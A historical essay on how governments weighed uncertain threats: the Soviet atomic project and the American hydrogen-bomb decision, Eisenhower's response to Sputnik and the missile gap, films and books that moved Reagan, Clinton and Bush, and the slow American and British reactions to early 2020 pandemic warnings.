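The decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), Stalin's small war cabinet, set up a Special Committee, chaired by Beria, to supervise everything from uranium mines to the finished bomb. Its nine members included Georgy Malenkov, one of the most powerful men in the party, and Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, but only two physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa. Most of the scientists sat on a technical council that examined proposals for the committee.

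The decree immediately reassigned senior officials. Boris Vannikov gave up the munitions ministry to run a new agency, the First Main Directorate, and one of Voznesensky's deputies dropped his other duties to help supply it. The committee had ten days to propose which institutes and factories the directorate should take over.

Beria's committee also had its own account at the State Bank. The committee decided how much money, labour and material the directorate needed, and the planners had to include those amounts in the budget. Roosevelt's first uranium committee, by comparison, had obtained $6,000 after three months.

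The clauses on authority barred every organisation and individual from interfering with the directorate, or even asking about its work, without special permission. Beria, who was responsible for delivering the Soviet bomb, also took charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs, including the reports on how the Americans had built theirs.

According to a much-repeated but second-hand story, Stalin told Vannikov and Kurchatov that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. The decree is better evidence of what he thought.

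Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov point out in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that the war had absorbed all the Soviet Union's resources and that Germany's defeat freed some of them. But Germany surrendered in May, and Stalin ordered nothing on this scale until August, after Hiroshima. He had known for years that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and now he knew that it worked and that they would use it.

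The American success also reduced the technical risk. In 1946, according to Goncharov and colleagues, the leaders of the Soviet project decided to copy the American designs as closely as possible, using material from spies. A resolution that June required the designers to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948. Their laboratory at Sarov, a settlement removed from published Soviet maps, could build without approved plans or cost estimates, and its workers received extra food while the rest of the country was on rations. The scientists still checked the American design themselves. They tested their version on 29 August 1949, about twenty months late.

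### The case against the Super

American aircraft and laboratories detected the Soviet test, and Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. American intelligence had expected a Soviet bomb to take about three more years. The surprise revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which Edward Teller had been promoting since the war.

A hydrogen bomb gets its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Physicists planned to use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. They expected to need some tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Deuterium is cheap, so once the reaction started, the explosion was limited only by the size of the bomb that an aircraft or ship could carry.

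The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949 under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They reported that no member would endorse the proposal (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

Part of its case was technical. The advisers were considering an explosion with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing atomic bombs, but expected it to damage an area only 20 to 100 times as large. Their figures fit the usual rule that blast radius grows with the cube root of the energy, which means that:

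area ratio ≈ (energy ratio)^(2/3), so 100 times the energy gives about 22 times the area, and 1,000 times gives 100

A very large bomb wastes much of its energy on the centre of the target, so the advisers could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. They also warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that it might take many tests.

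The rest of the case was moral and political. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the American stock of atomic bombs could inflict comparable damage. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted renunciation to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed a worldwide pledge without inspectors, and thought monitoring instruments would probably detect another country's test.

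The advisers thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

### Strauss, Teller and McMahon

Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the United States should respond to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb. In November 1949 he wrote to Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. Teller had made the technical argument to Fermi as early as October 1945. He wrote that if the bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, and Americans could at most delay it by some years.

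Three of the five commissioners opposed a crash programme, so Strauss looked for support elsewhere. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic matters at the State Department, described his efforts in the Foreign Service Journal (1969). Strauss lobbied Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who was under orders to cut military spending. With help from Teller and Ernest Lawrence, Strauss also urged Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, to intervene.

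McMahon's letter to the president, printed as *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, makes the fullest case for the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". He said the advisers contradicted themselves by calling the Super a wholly new kind of weapon while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs could answer it. Development would cost $200–300 million, he wrote, less than a sixth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. His main argument was that "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain".

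McMahon had little evidence that the Soviet Union was building a hydrogen bomb. He mentioned German scientists in Russia who had studied suitable reactors, and he thought Kapitsa's expertise in very low temperatures would help with liquid deuterium. But Kapitsa had quarrelled with Beria, left the Special Committee and lost his institute by 1946. McMahon's conclusion was still correct, because Andrei Sakharov and other Soviet physicists had been working on hydrogen bomb designs since 1948. McMahon was also right that intelligence agencies that had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years could not rule out another surprise.

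Truman gave the question to Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Paul Nitze, one of Acheson's planners, supplied the reasoning. It would be best if tests showed that the weapon was impossible. If it was possible, the United States had to assume that the Soviet Union was working on it. American work would probably speed up the Soviet effort, but the United States could not risk falling behind, so it should find out whether the weapon worked.

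A rival changes the arithmetic for a doubtful project. Without one, the chance of success has to be above C/V, the cost divided by the value. Now suppose that, if the weapon is possible, there is a chance q that the rival will build it, and that facing it without one's own would cost L. If building the weapon prevents that loss, then:

chance of success needed = C ÷ (V + q × L)

If there is no rival, a weapons project that costs $300 million and would be worth only $300 million in itself must be certain to work to justify its cost. If there is an even chance that a rival will build the weapon, and being without it would then mean a loss of $30 billion, the project needs only about a 2 per cent chance of working. An adviser who can make that loss vivid therefore has little need to prove that the weapon will work.

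The General Advisory Committee's objections mainly concerned L and q. It thought that the atomic stockpile already made L small, and that q was low because the Soviet Union was unlikely to succeed within a decade. Nitze accepted that an American programme would make a Soviet one more likely, which the formula ignores, but still recommended going ahead.

### Seven minutes at the White House

On 27 January 1950 a British diplomat told the State Department that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had taken part in the 1946 discussions of the Super at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Arneson wrote that the news was in the back of everyone's mind when Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met four days later, but that it was not dominant. Their report gave the weapon "at least a 50-50 chance" of working and recommended finding out whether it would work. They went to see Truman at 12.30.

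The meeting lasted about seven minutes. By the usual account, which comes from the participants, Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could do it. The others said they could, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice.

The exchange may have had little effect on Truman's decision. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1989), Arneson said that he, Acheson, Nitze and the department's legal adviser had all thought there "wasn't any choice". The Foreign Service Journal (1983), introducing an article by the historian Barton Bernstein, called the decision "virtually inevitable" given Truman's inclinations. Truman had probably made up his mind before the meeting, and the answer about the Russians gave him a reason that nobody in the room would dispute.

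In public, Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission only to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). According to The New York Review of Books, a secret order in early March called for an all-out effort. The government went on to build five new reactors in South Carolina. Acheson's committee had warned that a successful test would make the pressure to stockpile the weapon "virtually irresistible", but planning for production began more than two years before the test.

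### A design that did not work

In January 1950 nobody, Russian or American, knew how to build a hydrogen bomb of unlimited size. Teller's design was to light one end of a cylinder of deuterium so that the reaction would spread along it. Calculations that year by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others suggested that this would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed, and that the reaction would probably die out. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) concluded that it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible.

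In March 1951, Teller and Ulam worked out how to use the energy of the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. Wellerstein (2012) sets out the chronology in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* The first full-scale device, called Mike, was tested in November 1952 and released energy equal to about 10 million tons of TNT. It weighed more than 50 tons, too heavy for any aircraft to carry.

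| Forecast | Chance of success | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission plan, 1948 | Not stated | About 1958 |
| General Advisory Committee, October 1949 | Better than even | Within five years |
| McMahon, November 1949 | "Highly probable" | Early 1952 |
| Acheson's committee, January 1950 | At least even | Not stated |
| Los Alamos, August 1950 | Impossible to say | Not stated |

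McMahon's date was the most accurate, but he was lucky, because he had in mind a design that failed. The people working most closely on the problem became less confident after the president committed himself.

### Was the race necessary?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in 1975 that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. In his Scientific American article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he worked out what would probably have happened if Truman had refused to develop the bomb. Wellerstein retells the argument.

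In York's most probable case, the United States would still have tested a very large fission bomb, equal to 500,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet Union would still have tested its device of August 1953, which got some of its energy from fusion. That device yielded 400,000 tons and could not be scaled up to millions. The Soviet test would have prompted an American crash programme, which would have produced a true hydrogen bomb in 1955 or 1956. York thought Soviet scientists would have taken longer to build a true hydrogen bomb if the Mike test had not shown them it was possible.

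In his worst case, the Soviet Union would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it actually did, and the Americans would have tested theirs at about the same time. The United States would then have had about 3,000 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 200.

Wellerstein is more or less persuaded by York's argument, but he asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea in 1951 without the crash programme. If not, the United States might have finished second. York also had hindsight. Truman did not know in 1950 how long the Soviet Union would take, and the last forecast had been badly wrong.

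The argument for acting is that a government that waits for a rival's test before starting will be years behind. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategy paper that followed Truman's decision, warned that a Soviet lead would greatly increase the risk of pressure or attack. How much the delay matters depends on what other deterrent the country has. The United States had such a large lead in atomic bombs and aircraft that it could probably have safely come second for a while, as the advisers had argued. The same delay would be dangerous for a country with no other deterrent, which was Stalin's position in August 1945.

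The argument against acting is that each government can treat the other's work as a reason for its own. Acheson's committee reasoned that the Soviet Union must assume there was an American programme, especially after so much public discussion, and would therefore make an intensive effort. Soviet officials could reason in the same way. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government formally ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb, although neither government had a design that could produce an explosion as large as both feared. Soviet physicists had already begun work, so Truman did not start the project, but he probably raised its priority.

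Fear of a rival can be mistaken as well as self-fulfilling. Germany never came close to building the bomb that Szilárd worried about in 1939. Soviet officials later had to decide how seriously to take Reagan's missile defence, which did not work.

### Eisenhower and Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of the R-7, the missile that had jumped far ahead of the trend in ocean-crossing speeds. Arneson recalled three decades later that Sputnik had "terrified the whole country". A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a bomb to an American city, and newspapers and members of Congress said so for months.

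Dwight Eisenhower was much calmer. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since July 1956, and he knew that the Soviet Union had been testing a long-range missile in the summer of 1957. On 8 October his deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told him that the Army could have launched a satellite a year or more earlier with an existing rocket. Quarles added that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a favour, because Sputnik helped to establish that satellites could pass freely over other countries. The Americans were planning spy satellites. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota".

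Eisenhower had also been warned about the public reaction. A policy paper he approved in 1955 predicted that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. He accepted the forecast but gave it a low priority, which was a political mistake, though it did little military harm.

Yet within a year Eisenhower had created two new institutions. Rabi, by then chairman of a part-time committee of science advisers, met him on 15 October 1957 and told him he needed a scientific adviser at his side. Eisenhower liked the idea, and on 7 November he announced on television that James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would take the job full time. Killian had led an earlier study of surprise attack that helped bring about the U-2, so Eisenhower had good reason to trust him. The appointment reassured the public and gave the president someone outside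 the armed services who could check their claims about missiles.

Eisenhower was much less eager for a space agency. In February 1958 he told Republican leaders that he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, than be able to hit the moon, since the country had no enemies there. At first he was inclined to leave space to the Defense Department. But the Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, was holding hearings on how the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union, and Killian's committee recommended a civilian agency. Eisenhower sent Congress a bill in April, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration opened on 1 October 1958.

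Sputnik does not seem to have frightened Eisenhower, although his public acts alone would suggest that it did. Notes of his private meetings suggest he was not afraid, as does his refusal to spend money where he thought the danger exaggerated. The clearest example is his response to a proposal he received on the day he announced Killian's appointment.

### The Gaither report and the missile gap

The Gaither report, named after the committee's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, began as a study of civil defence. Nitze, who had argued for testing the Super, wrote much of the final text. The report warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, roughly half of it for fallout shelters. The whole defence budget was then about $38 billion a year.

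Eisenhower rejected most of the committee's programme. He thought it underrated existing American forces, and he worried about the cost to the economy. Most of the committee apparently knew nothing about the U-2. He sped up some missile programmes and the dispersal of bombers, but refused to publish the report. Its gloomiest findings leaked to the newspapers in December.

That month the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have about a hundred intercontinental missiles within two years or so, and perhaps five hundred a few years later. These were estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians and journalists tended to treat them as forecasts of what the factories would produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused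 Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap".

Eisenhower doubted there was a missile gap but could not publicly explain why without revealing the U-2 flights. His evidence was also incomplete, because the aircraft had covered only part of the country and could have missed missiles elsewhere. Khrushchev could have built more missiles, but he chose to wait for a better one than the R-7, which was slow to fuel and needed an enormous launch site.

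American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was about four. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. The administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Some of Kennedy's White House advisers thought about 600 would be enough, but the Air Force and its supporters in Congress wanted many more.

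## How films and books moved Reagan and Bush

Several presidents became interested in a danger after seeing a film or reading a book. Ronald Reagan's interest was followed by a security directive, and George W. Bush's by a request for billions of dollars. Presidents in this position usually have no evidence to check the story against that is comparable to the U-2 photographs Eisenhower could use to check the Gaither committee's fears.

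### Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames* is a thriller about a teenager who breaks into a military computer from his bedroom and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters and a family friend, had arranged the showing. Four days later, at a meeting with his advisers and 16 members of Congress about a new missile, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot.

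According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos and studies followed. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145, which put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of protecting sensitive government computer systems.

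The film's plot was more plausible than those of most thrillers. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, who had been warning since 1967 that outsiders could get into computers connected to a network. Ware's warning reached Reagan through the film in 1983.

Reagan's question was probably not the only cause of the directive. In October 1983 the government's audit office, GAO, told Congress that the country needed a comprehensive policy (*Telecommunications Security and Privacy*, 1983). CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) dates one draft to 1 September, less than three months after Vessey's answer. Another draft was mainly concerned with the "hostile intelligence threat", meaning foreign spies and not teenagers. The agencies had their own reasons for wanting a directive, and the president's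 interest probably helped them get it sooner.

Many in Congress disliked giving a spy agency authority over civilian computers, and a 1987 law gave a civilian agency responsibility for most unclassified systems. President George H. W. Bush replaced the directive in 1990.

### *The Day After*

In October 1983 Reagan watched an advance tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October (Reagan 1983), he called it "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November.

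People often credit the film with turning Reagan towards arms control. He did change his tone, giving a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. According to a popular story, he sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film, but Meyer has said no such telegram existed.

The autumn of 1983 gave Reagan other reasons to worry. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Reagan later wrote that if the pilot had made a mistake, a Soviet officer near a nuclear button could make a worse one. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and intelligence reports later suggested that it had alarmed some Soviet officials. On 18 November Vessey and the defence secretary briefed Reagan on the American plan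 for nuclear war. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day calls the briefing "a most sobering experience".

The same entry records that Reagan wanted to assure the Soviets, whom he thought "paranoid about being attacked", that nobody intended to attack them. But he dismissed *The Day After* as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to use it as an argument for continuing his policy.

Historians disagree about how much these events changed Reagan. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the events, including the film, together persuaded him to seek better relations with the Soviet Union before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Paul Lettow, in a 2005 book on Reagan's nuclear views, shows that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years. Lettow's evidence makes it unlikely that the film gave Reagan this belief, though it may have made it more urgent. Nobody has traced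 an order to the film, as they have to *WarGames*.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

Bill Clinton's case began with a novel, Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, in which a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. According to Crowley's *Germs*, a review of a book on biological weapons, a molecular biologist at a New Year gathering in 1997 urged Clinton to read the novel. Clinton then urged other people to read it.

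On 10 April 1998 Clinton held a discussion of genetic engineering and biological weapons at the White House. *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (White House, 1998) lists seven outside experts, including the Nobel-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Craig Venter, who was sequencing genomes. The secretaries of defence and health, the attorney general and the director of the CIA also took part. Within a year Clinton had appointed a national coordinator and was asking for several hundred million dollars for research.

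Clinton gave his own explanation in *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), printed in his official papers. He said the sources Preston listed for the novel seemed "fairly credible", but he also mentioned the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the Oklahoma City bombing and the size of the old Soviet weapons programmes. The government had been working on the problem well before he read the book. The Marines had set up a response unit in 1996, and Salon (1997) reported three years of study and exercises in American cities.

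Critics thought Clinton had overreacted. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) criticized the government for being about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in response to a work of fiction. Lederberg himself later warned that exaggerating the power of germ weapons might inspire terrorists to try them.

In the interview, Clinton tried to judge the odds. He said people should not worry much about an attack on any American city in the very near term, but he thought it "highly likely" that some group would use or threaten to use such weapons within a few years. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax to news organisations and senators, and five people died.

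### Bush reads about 1918

John Barry's *The Great Influenza* is a history of the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. According to Time, George W. Bush began reading it in July 2005 and finished it at his Texas ranch that August. Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser, recalled in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* that Bush gave her his copy and said, "Look, this happens every 100 years. We need a national strategy."

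Townsend was already dealing with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, and she and other aides had doubts. Bush answered that a pandemic might not happen while they were in office but that the country needed the plan. Telling the story fifteen years later, Townsend remembered an advance copy of a new book, but Barry had published it in February 2004. Bush may have had a proof of the paperback.

His remarks at the time are better evidence. At a press conference on 4 October, printed in Public Papers of the Presidents (2005), Bush said he had read Barry's book to get a better idea of "what the decisionmaking process would be". He then asked whether he should quarantine a part of the country where flu broke out, how he would enforce the quarantine, and whether he should use the army. Several governors disliked his answer about the army.

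On 1 November Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion. In *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, Bush (2005) explained the danger from H5N1, a bird flu that had infected more than 120 people in Asia since late 2003 and killed more than 60. The virus did not yet spread easily between people. He admitted that scientists could not say when the next pandemic would come or how severe it would be.

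Much else happened that year, as the dates show.

| 2005 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The administration asks for $120 million for pandemic preparations |
| April | Bush adds pandemic flu to the diseases that justify quarantine |
| July | The administration asks for another $150 million; Bush starts Barry's book |
| August | H5N1 spreads in Siberia; Bush finishes the book; Hurricane Katrina floods New Orleans |
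| September | The Senate votes nearly $4 billion for pandemic preparations |
| October | H5N1 reaches Europe; Bush discusses the book in public |
| November | Bush asks for $7.1 billion |

The health department had also published a draft pandemic plan in August 2004, so Bush did not learn about the problem from Barry. But in less than four months, the administration's request grew from $270 million for one year to $7.1 billion over three years. The book, the spread of the virus and Katrina all fall within that period, so it is impossible to separate their effects with confidence.

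Hurricane Katrina probably did the most to move Congress and the cabinet. Michael Leavitt, the health secretary, said the storm had taught him to think about the unthinkable, according to Trust for America's Health's *Covering the Pandemic Flu Threat* (2006). The White House also had a political motive, because the public blamed it for the slow response to Katrina. The Senate approved funding a month before Bush asked for it, so Congress would probably have spent billions anyway. The book most likely influenced Bush, who pushed doubtful aides to write a strategy for the whole government, not just the health department.

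### What the money bought

The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) follows the request through Congress. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005, close to the amount the Senate had already voted for, and another $2.3 billion in June 2006. It never provided the remaining $1.2 billion in the form Bush had requested. In 2007 Bush vetoed two large spending bills, one with $625 million for pandemic flu and the other with $764 million, because of other parts of the bills.

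The largest item in Bush's request was $2.8 billion to develop vaccines grown in cells. Manufacturers grew nearly all flu vaccine in chicken eggs, which took many months, and only one company made it in the United States. Bush wanted enough vaccine for every American within six months of the start of a pandemic. He also asked for $1.2 billion to buy enough H5N1 vaccine for 20 million people and $1 billion for antiviral drugs.

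The vaccine factories lasted. In *Flu Season*, Robert Kadlec (2019), the health department's head of emergency preparedness, told Congress that the country could make more than 600 million doses in six months, up from about 60 million. Regulators had licensed a cell-based vaccine and another that needed no eggs. But most American production still relied on eggs, and Kadlec listed gaps in tests, treatments and supplies.

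Beyond what Bush had asked Congress to buy, the strategy also led to work on slowing an epidemic before a vaccine was ready. In 2005 the White House recruited two doctors, Richard Hatchett and Carter Mecher, to work on its plans. Lipton and Steinhauer (2020) describe the doctors' search for ways to do this in *The untold story of the birth of social distancing*. Robert Glass, a government scientist, sent Mecher a model that had begun as a school project by Glass's 14-year-old daughter. In its imaginary town of 10,000 people, half caught the disease if the schools stayed open, but only 500 did if they closed.

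Mecher's team then compared 17 American cities in 1918, and a separate group studied 43. Both found that cities that closed schools and banned gatherings early had fewer deaths. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, objected that closures would do serious social and economic damage and that teenagers would meet at the mall instead. The government adopted the policy anyway in February 2007, and it was the basis for the American lockdowns of 2020, which followed a slow response to warnings that spring.

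Attention to the plan was hard to sustain. Tom Bossert, who worked for Bush and later for Donald Trump, said that funds and staff became harder to justify as time passed. Officials shelved large parts of the plan. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $766 million that the government had promised Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine.

### What a story leaves out

*WarGames* and *The Great Influenza* were useful because the film gave Reagan a question to ask Vessey and the book let Bush work through a president's decisions in order. Neither showed how likely its events were. Barry's book covers the worst flu pandemic of the 20th century. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were milder, though they killed tens of thousands of Americans, so someone who read only his book would probably overestimate the next one.

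Officials could have supplied rough odds. Three pandemics in a hundred years suggests a chance of about 3 per cent a year, so:

chance of at least one in ten years ≈ 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

Kadlec cited an estimate by White House economists that a flu pandemic would cost between $413 billion and $3.79 trillion. Even at the lower figure, the expected loss over ten years is about $108 billion, so Bush's $7.1 billion would pay for itself if it prevented about 7 per cent of that. This argument is much duller than Barry's, and it assumes that the next pandemic would be at least moderately severe, whereas the 2009 pandemic was mild.

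Experiments suggest why presidents might remember a book better than a statistic. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann showed participants a statistic summarising many reviews for some imaginary products, and a single review with a descriptive story for others. Participants judged the products immediately and again a day later. Over that day, the effect of the statistics on their beliefs shrank by 73 per cent, and the effect of the stories by 32 per cent.

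An older and more famous experiment is less reliable. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave people $5 and asked them to donate to a charity. People who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, and people who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. People who saw both gave $1.43, which suggested that adding figures weakens a story. But when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand people, they found no such difference.

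Unlike these participants, a president has a staff who can check a story, and how much the story matters depends heavily on what they find.

### Churchill and H. G. Wells

Churchill had been reading H. G. Wells since about 1900 and knew him personally. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914) described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" on cities. Churchill later wrote articles on nuclear energy, so if stories were enough to persuade a leader, he should have been the first to back a bomb.

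On 5 August 1939, three days after the date on Einstein's letter, Churchill wrote to the air minister to calm fears of a German uranium weapon. He relied on Lindemann, who thought that any such weapon was years away and would probably be little more powerful than existing explosives. That was a reasonable view before Frisch and Peierls did their calculation. Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, but he seems not to have pressed anyone about uranium until Lindemann sent him the MAUD Committee's findings fifteen months later.

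Churchill's reading may have helped him agree quickly then, but it had not made him act earlier, because he had already asked his expert, Lindemann, who told him the matter could wait. Vessey, by contrast, told Reagan that the danger was worse than he thought.

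## Why pandemic warnings failed to persuade in early 2020

Reagan's officials could spend fifteen months answering his question about *WarGames*, but leaders have far less time to respond to a fast-spreading virus. In January and February 2020, officials and scientists warned the American and British governments that the new coronavirus from Wuhan could kill hundreds of thousands of their citizens. Donald Trump and Boris Johnson each heard some of these warnings, but both waited until 16 March to ask the whole public to keep apart.

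### Washington, January to March

Alex Azar, the health secretary, first spoke to Trump about the virus by phone on 18 January. According to officials who later talked to American newspapers, Trump interrupted to ask about vaping. On 22 January Trump told an interviewer that the situation was "totally under control". Intelligence officers raised the virus in his briefing the next day, though Trump later said they had made it sound not threatening.

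Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, warned Trump much more bluntly. He said the virus would be "the largest national security crisis" of Trump's presidency and urged him to restrict travel from China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top aide told Trump in January*. The journalist Bob Woodward, who interviewed Trump repeatedly that year, dates the warning to a meeting on 28 January. O'Brien's deputy, Matthew Pottinger, had covered the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related virus, as a journalist in China. By Woodward's account, Pottinger compared the new virus with the 1918 flu.

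Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, also pressed for a travel ban in a memo dated 29 January. He had campaigned against trade with China for years, so colleagues could easily take the memo as part of that campaign.

| Date | Who warned | Figure | Request | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | O'Brien and Pottinger | Comparison with 1918 | Limits on travel from China | Announced them on 31 January |
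| 29 January | Navarro, first memo | Over half a million American deaths at worst | An immediate travel ban | The same; said later that he had not seen the memo |
| 23 February | Navarro, second memo | Up to 100 million infections and 1–2 million deaths | At least $3 billion for equipment, drugs, vaccines and tests | His administration asked Congress for $2.5 billion the next day |
| 25 February | Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control | None | Public preparation for closures | Put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response |
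| Mid-March | Deborah Birx and Anthony Fauci, health advisers | Projections of up to 2.2 million deaths | National social distancing | Issued guidelines for 15 days on 16 March |

In January, Trump approved the travel limits his advisers asked for. The order barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, but Americans could still fly home, so it could only slow the virus. It also took few resources and was easy to reverse, like the uranium committee that Roosevelt appointed in 1939. The day before the announcement, Trump tweeted "Only 5 people in U.S., all in good recovery" (Trump, 2020, *Tweets of January 30, 2020*).

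The people who had warned Trump in private were milder in public. On 2 February O'Brien said that China had been more transparent than in past crises, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2020). Trump later told Woodward that he did not remember O'Brien's warning.

Trump seems to have believed that the virus was dangerous. On 7 February he told Bob Woodward, on tape, that it was deadlier than even a severe flu. On 19 March he said that he had always wanted to "play it down" because he did not want to cause a panic. If the recordings reflect what he thought, his advisers had got his attention and largely convinced him of the danger, but had persuaded him to commit to little beyond the travel limits.

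The administration must have been preparing its request for $2.5 billion, about half of it new money, before Navarro's second memo arrived. Messonnier's warning had a more visible effect, because share prices fell and Trump complained to Azar. The next evening Trump spoke from the White House and predicted that the country's 15 known cases would soon be "close to zero". Sherwood and Lee, in *What to Know in Washington*, described the address as an attempt to unite his administration after mixed messages.

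Then, within a few days, hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing, share prices collapsed, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March. Trump stopped most travel from Europe that day, declared a national emergency on the 13th and issued the distancing guidelines on the 16th. No surviving record shows whether the hospitals, the markets or the WHO's declaration influenced him most.

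Trump often said that nobody could have predicted such a pandemic, but The American Scholar's *Pandemic Preparation* mentions a list of 16 laws and presidential memoranda on pandemics from before his term. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's majority report (2022) concluded that the government had repeated its failures over Hurricane Katrina, including failing to prepare for a disaster that others had forecast.

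### London, February to March

British warnings went through a more orderly system. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings together scientists under the government's chief scientific adviser, then Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer for England, Chris Whitty. It first discussed the virus on 22 January. COBR, the government's emergency committee, met two days later under Matt Hancock, the health secretary, but Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair it until 2 March. Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the half-term holiday in February, according to *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025).

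SAGE's minutes for 27 February contain a "reasonable worst case", the worst outcome that planners should prepare for. In it, 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus and 1 per cent of those people would die. For a country of 67 million:

67 million × 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 540,000 deaths

The figure of 540,000 was a planning assumption, and SAGE did not ask for any closures alongside it. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, Whitty and Vallance advised until 14 and 15 March that restrictions should start only nearer the peak, partly because the public might tire of them. SAGE's minutes for 13 March record that its members unanimously expected a second peak if the government tried to suppress the virus completely. A prime minister who heard the figure could reasonably conclude that his scientists had a plan for it.

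Johnson showed little alarm. On 7 March he texted Hancock to ask whether he could do anything to help, then left for a rugby match, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

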